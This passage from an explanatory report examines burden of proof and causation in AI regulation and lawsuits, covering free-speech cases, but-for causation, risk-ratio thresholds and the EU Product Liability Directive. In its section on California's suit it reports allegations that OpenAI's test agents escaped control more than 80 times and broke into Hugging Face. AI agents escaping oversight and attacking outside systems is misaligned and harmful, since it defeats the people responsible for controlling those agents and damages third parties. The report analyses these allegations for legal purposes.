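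The burden of a rule depends on whom it covers. The July FRONTIER Act would require continuing outside assessments only for developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A required wait before using a much stronger model would first affect whichever company had one, though it could also protect that company if its rivals had to wait too. Amodei's commercial interest is a good reason to examine who would bear the burden of each rule, but it does not show whether the danger is real.

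None of the decisions in the table rested on proof that access had already caused harm, and none of the proposed laws would require such proof.

| Decision or proposal | Evidence relied on or required | Burden of proof |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| Anthropic's safeguards for Opus 4, May 2025 | Better proxy-task scores and testers' reports | Anthropic had to rule the danger out |
| OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Small gains over models already near the threshold | OpenAI acted without ruling the danger in |
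| NTIA on open weights, July 2024 | Too little evidence of marginal risk | Supporters of a restriction |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Developer's tests and risk assessment | Developer must find the risks acceptable |
| China's draft controls, October 2026 | Technology appears on a list | Exporter must obtain a licence |
| FRONTIER Act emergency order, July version | Written finding of imminent catastrophic risk | Secretary of Commerce |
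| MONITOR Act, December 2026 | Independent testing before release | Developer must obtain approval |
| SAFE AI Act, ordinary releases | Government tests against federal standards | Developer must meet the standards |
| SAFE AI Act, emergencies | Serious and immediate danger | Government |

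## What courts require as proof of causation

Courts may have to decide whether a government was allowed to restrict access to an AI system, and whether a developer must pay someone its system has hurt. The two questions require different evidence. In the United States, the first often depends on constitutional free speech protections, and the second mainly on ordinary injury law.

### Violent video games

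In 2005 California banned the sale or rental of violent video games to minors. Supporters of the ban could cite a joint statement by medical organisations that well over 1,000 studies linked media violence causally to aggression in some children. The US Supreme Court struck the law down anyway in *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011).

The Court treated games as speech and applied strict scrutiny. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2011) explains that this test requires the government to prove that its law is necessary to serve a compelling interest and that no less restrictive alternative is available. California conceded that it could not show a direct causal link between the games and harm to minors, but argued that legislators needed only to predict one. The Court rejected this argument and ruled against California because the state bore the burden of proof and its proof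 was "ambiguous".

Justice Scalia, writing for the majority, objected that nearly all the research was based on correlation. Aggressive children may choose violent games, for example, so aggression and violent games can go together even if the games have no effect. Some of the studies were experiments, which avoid this problem, but they measured outcomes such as how loud a noise children made just after playing. Uplift trials are similarly limited because they measure success at a harmless task. The majority also thought any effect of the games was small and no different from that of other media, such as cartoons, which California had not restricted. In the terms used for AI, the state had not shown marginal risk.

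Before the ruling, Sacks, Bushman and Anderson's *Do Violent Video Games Harm Children?* compared the scientific experts who had signed briefs on each side and considered California's better qualified. Bushman and Anderson were prominent researchers on media violence. But however well qualified the experts were, findings about loud noise could not prove real injury.

### Advice to terrorist groups

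A year before *Brown*, the Court had accepted much less evidence. Federal law made it a crime to give "material support", including training and expert advice, to foreign groups the government had listed as terrorist organisations. The Humanitarian Law Project wanted to teach one of them, the Kurdistan Workers' Party, how to settle disputes peacefully and petition the United Nations.

In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups how to resolve disputes peacefully. The majority gave significant weight to the factual conclusions of Congress and the executive, because they know more about national security than judges do. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that even peaceful help could free up resources for violence. The government did not have to show that similar lessons had led to an attack. Three justices dissented,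 partly because they saw too little evidence that the lessons would contribute to terrorism.

According to Justia's *Material Support of Terrorist Organizations*, the ruling covers only speech made to the listed groups, under their direction or in coordination with them. People remained free to defend the same groups independently.

### What an AI access rule would resemble

The licence requirement of June 2026 looks more like *Holder*, because it concerned foreign access to a technology with military uses. But it covered every foreign person rather than a list of dangerous groups. A law against answering anyone's questions about certain viruses would look more like *Brown*, because it would restrict the general public's access to information based on its subject.

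A rule aimed at biological weapons would have features of both cases. Preventing an epidemic is a much stronger interest than preventing childhood aggression, and judges would probably be more willing to accept expert predictions about it. But a government under strict scrutiny would have trouble defending a ban if identity checks worked as well, or if anyone could download another model that gives the same answers.

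These requirements apply only if the rule restricts speech. Model weights are numbers, but a developer could compare publishing them to publishing source code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a federal appeals court held that a program for decrypting DVDs was speech, but still upheld a ban on posting it online. The court applied a less demanding test, called intermediate scrutiny, because the ban targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

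| How judges classify the rule | Test | Evidence of harm the government needs |
| :--- | :--- | :--- |
| It restricts speech because of its content | Strict scrutiny | Proof of an actual problem; in *Brown*, a direct causal link |
| It restricts what software does, and only incidentally speech | Intermediate scrutiny | Substantial evidence for a reasonable prediction |
| It does not restrict speech | Rational basis | A plausible reason |

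The best-known ruling on a chatbot's output came in May 2025, in a case over a teenager's suicide. The developer, Character Technologies, argued that free speech protected its chatbot's output. According to Futurism, Judge Anne Conway replied that the companies had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech". Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that she let most of the claims continue, including wrongful death. This was a trial judge's ruling at an early stage of the case, and other judges do not have to follow it. By late 2026 no appeals court appears to have settled whether outputs or weights are speech.

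### What an injured person has to prove

Someone who sues a developer must usually prove each part of the case on the balance of probabilities, meaning that it is more likely true than not. Causation is ordinarily decided by the but-for test, which requires the claimant to show that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct.

The counterfactual depends on what the developer did wrong. If the developer should never have released a model, the comparison is with a world without that model. If its only mistake was to leave out a filter, the comparison is with the same model plus the filter, and the claimant loses if the attacker would have got round the filter. Trials that compare a model with a search engine do not measure what difference a filter would have made.

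The but-for test gives a strange result when either of two causes would have been enough. If two people carelessly start fires that merge and burn down a house, neither fire passes the test, because the other would have destroyed the house anyway. Many courts therefore ask whether each person's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. California's standard jury instructions define this as a factor that a reasonable person would consider to have contributed to the harm, and that was more than remote or trivial. Except in cases like the two fires, conduct does not count if the same harm would have happened without it, so claimants usually still have to meet the but-for test.

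If an attacker combines answers from two models, either of which would have been enough, the case resembles that of the two fires. The case is harder if the attacker uses one model but could have used another, because the second model contributed nothing to the attack. Judges would have to decide whether the availability of the second model excuses the developer of the first.

An attacker's crime can also defeat a claim against a developer, because a third person's deliberate crime can be a "superseding cause" that relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. It generally does not if the risk of that crime is what made the earlier conduct careless. For example, a stranger's theft does not excuse a hotel that gave the stranger the key to a guest's room. A developer whose own tests predicted a kind of attack will likewise find it hard to call that attack unforeseeable. A capability evaluation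 can therefore help a claimant even though it does not show that the model caused the harm.

### The doubling of risk

Courts use statistics in these cases when nobody can tell directly what caused a particular injury. The probability of necessity, given earlier as (RR − 1) / RR, is above 50 per cent only if the risk ratio, RR, is above 2. Many judges have therefore read "more likely than not" to require that exposure more than doubled the risk. A federal appeals court did so in 1995, in the *Daubert* litigation over whether the morning-sickness drug Bendectin caused birth defects.

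On this reading, the Active Site trial's pooled ratio of 1.42 would not be enough to win a case. The result of the penetration testing trial might be enough, because testers with a coding agent were 4.3 times as likely to find a weakness inside the internal network, which gives a probability of necessity of about 77 per cent.

One objection to the rule is that a victim recovers either full damages or nothing. In the earlier table where AI helped every attacker equally, 200 attacks with AI succeeded, and AI was necessary for 80 of them, or 40 per cent. If all 200 victims sued and the court knew only that the attackers had used AI, every victim would lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 80 break-ins that would not have happened without its model.

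Defenders of the rule can reply that it produces fewer wrong verdicts, because rejecting all 200 claims is wrong 80 times and accepting them all is wrong 120 times. Better evidence about each attacker would reduce the errors further. If the court knew which attackers were unskilled, it would award damages to their 72 victims and reject the other 128 claims. It would then be wrong 56 times, 24 times against the developer and 32 times against a victim. A court could instead order the developer to pay all 200 victims 40 per cent of their losses, which would make its total bill about right if the losses were equal. American courts rarely award damages this way.

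Another objection is that a ratio from a study describes a group, not the person in court. A chat transcript might show that one attacker was stuck until the model supplied a missing step, which is good evidence of necessity even if the average ratio is 1.4, or that an attacker already had everything needed even though the ratio is 4. The ratio can also understate the model's role, because the formula gives only a minimum when a model spoils some attacks or makes others happen sooner. Doubling is a sensible starting point when a well-conducted study is the only evidence, but it is a poor substitute for evidence about the case itself.

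### California's suit against OpenAI

In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI removed protections it builds into its public models and used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped.

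Causation is easier to argue here than in most AI cases, because no outside criminal chose to attack Hugging Face. The state has to show that better isolation or monitoring by OpenAI would have prevented the break-in. If the missed warnings were as clear as the complaint alleges, that seems likely.

The state is also asking the court to address future danger. It says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure shows the break-in was not an isolated failure, but judging how often control fails would also require knowing how many tests were run.

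*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI's conduct a "public nuisance" and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any resulting profits. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified, and that it had strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

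Public nuisance law can allow the state to prove causation for a whole community without tracing each injury. In 2017 a California appeals court held three companies liable for promoting lead paint for home interiors, although prosecutors had not shown whose paint was in which house. But the court excluded houses built after 1950 because it found too little evidence connecting the companies' promotion to lead paint in those houses.

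California also claims that OpenAI misled the public about safety. Under the state's unfair competition law, the attorney general can win that claim without showing that the statements caused anyone a loss. Private claimants must have lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. That requirement could matter in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), in which four non-profits sue five AI companies over similar incidents.

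### Suits over shootings

Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, sued OpenAI in May 2026. She alleges that the accused gunman, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the area near the student union was busiest (PBS). She also alleges that his conversations would have led "any thinking human" to see that he was planning to hurt people, and that ChatGPT either "failed to connect the dots" or was never designed to (quoted in News From The States).

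The claim that OpenAI wrongly gave the gunman information and the claim that it should have alerted someone require different proof of causation. For the first, the question is whether he would have carried out the same attack without the information. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI told the Associated Press its answers could be "found broadly across public sources on the internet". That is a marginal-risk argument, and a fairly strong one for a question about busy times on a campus. It does not apply to the second claim, for which the family would have to show that an alert would have reached the police in time and that they would have stopped him.

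OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case. It argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI knew more in the case of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who killed eight people and then herself at Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI banned her account in June 2025 after she described gun violence. Its staff discussed calling the police but decided not to. Despite the ban, she was using ChatGPT again that autumn.

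Victims and their families accuse OpenAI of negligence and of aiding and abetting the attack. OpenAI denies that it had a psychotherapist's duty to warn. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also counts over 1,800 refusals in the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT, and at least 500 suggestions that she seek professional help. The refusals are good evidence that the safeguards often worked, but they do not show what she learned from the answers she got. OpenAI adds that she complained about a newer version of ChatGPT and said she would switch to other AI tools, after which her use fell by more than 90 per cent. This weakens the claim that the newer version helped her, but she could have planned part of the attack earlier.

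The judge refused to keep the conversations sealed, allowing only limited redactions, but had not ruled on causation by early December. No court appears to have ruled on causation in the Florida case either. Some claimants in other suits have pleaded the but-for test directly. One estate claims that a murder-suicide "would not have occurred but for" a man's relationship with ChatGPT, according to Courthouse News. Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al* reports that a judge let that suit continue in April 2026, but only because a related state case might not resolve it.

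### The European presumption of causation

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, makes causation easier to prove. It applies to products, including software such as AI systems, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person does not have to show that the developer was careless, but normally still has to prove that the product was defective, that damage occurred, and that the defect caused it.

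A court must presume that the defect caused the damage in either of two situations:

- The claimant has established the defect, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with it.
- The claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving causation, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and shows that a causal link is likely. This applies only if the difficulty remains after the company has disclosed its evidence.

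The court can also presume the defect itself, for instance if the company fails to disclose relevant evidence after a judge orders it to. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Suppose a fault switches off a model's filter for questions about poisons, and a user then poisons a neighbour. If the court finds that the fault was a defect, the neighbour could argue that poisoning is the kind of damage to expect from such a defect. The developer might then have to show that the poisoner already had the recipe. The counterfactual would be the same as before, but the developer would lose if nobody could establish it. The poisoner's crime would not reduce the developer's liability to the neighbour if the defect was also a cause.

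The Directive will help fewer victims of AI misuse than this example suggests. It compensates individuals for death, injury, and damage to private property or data, so a company cannot use it when hackers break into its network. Its preamble also says that information is not a product. Under the previous directive, the EU's highest court ruled in 2021 that inaccurate advice in a health column did not make the newspaper a defective product. The column had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. Developers may compare a chatbot's bad answer to that column. Claimants can reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer, and courts have not yet decided which view is right.

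### From compensation to restriction

The reasons for the European presumption of causation in lawsuits by injured people do not all apply when officials restrict access. By the time of a lawsuit, someone has been hurt, and either that person or the developer has to bear the loss. The developer also holds most of the evidence. If officials restrict access by mistake, they take a useful tool away from people who have harmed nobody, whereas a court's mistake moves money between the injured person and the developer.

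A judgment that relies on the presumption is also weak evidence that access causes harm in general, because the judge presumed part of what an official would want to know.

A developer's victory in court does not show that a restriction would be wrong. A court that puts the probability of causation at 30 per cent should normally reject a claim for damages, but under the expected-cost rule a restriction can be justified at 8 per cent.

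The best legal argument for restricting access in advance is that suing after the harm sometimes cannot compensate the victims. The economist Steven Shavell argued in 1984 that safety regulation has advantages over lawsuits when those who cause harm could not pay for all of it or would often not be sued. Both conditions apply to a large epidemic that someone started with help from an open-weight model, but much less to a single theft committed through a hosted model, because the developer has money to pay damages and transcripts that can serve as evidence.

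Courts can also restrict developers. In September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked a judge to temporarily stop OpenAI from developing new models until it had added safety measures, according to *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026). A judge considering a temporary order usually has to predict who will win and weigh the harm of waiting against the harm of acting before either side has fully proved its case.
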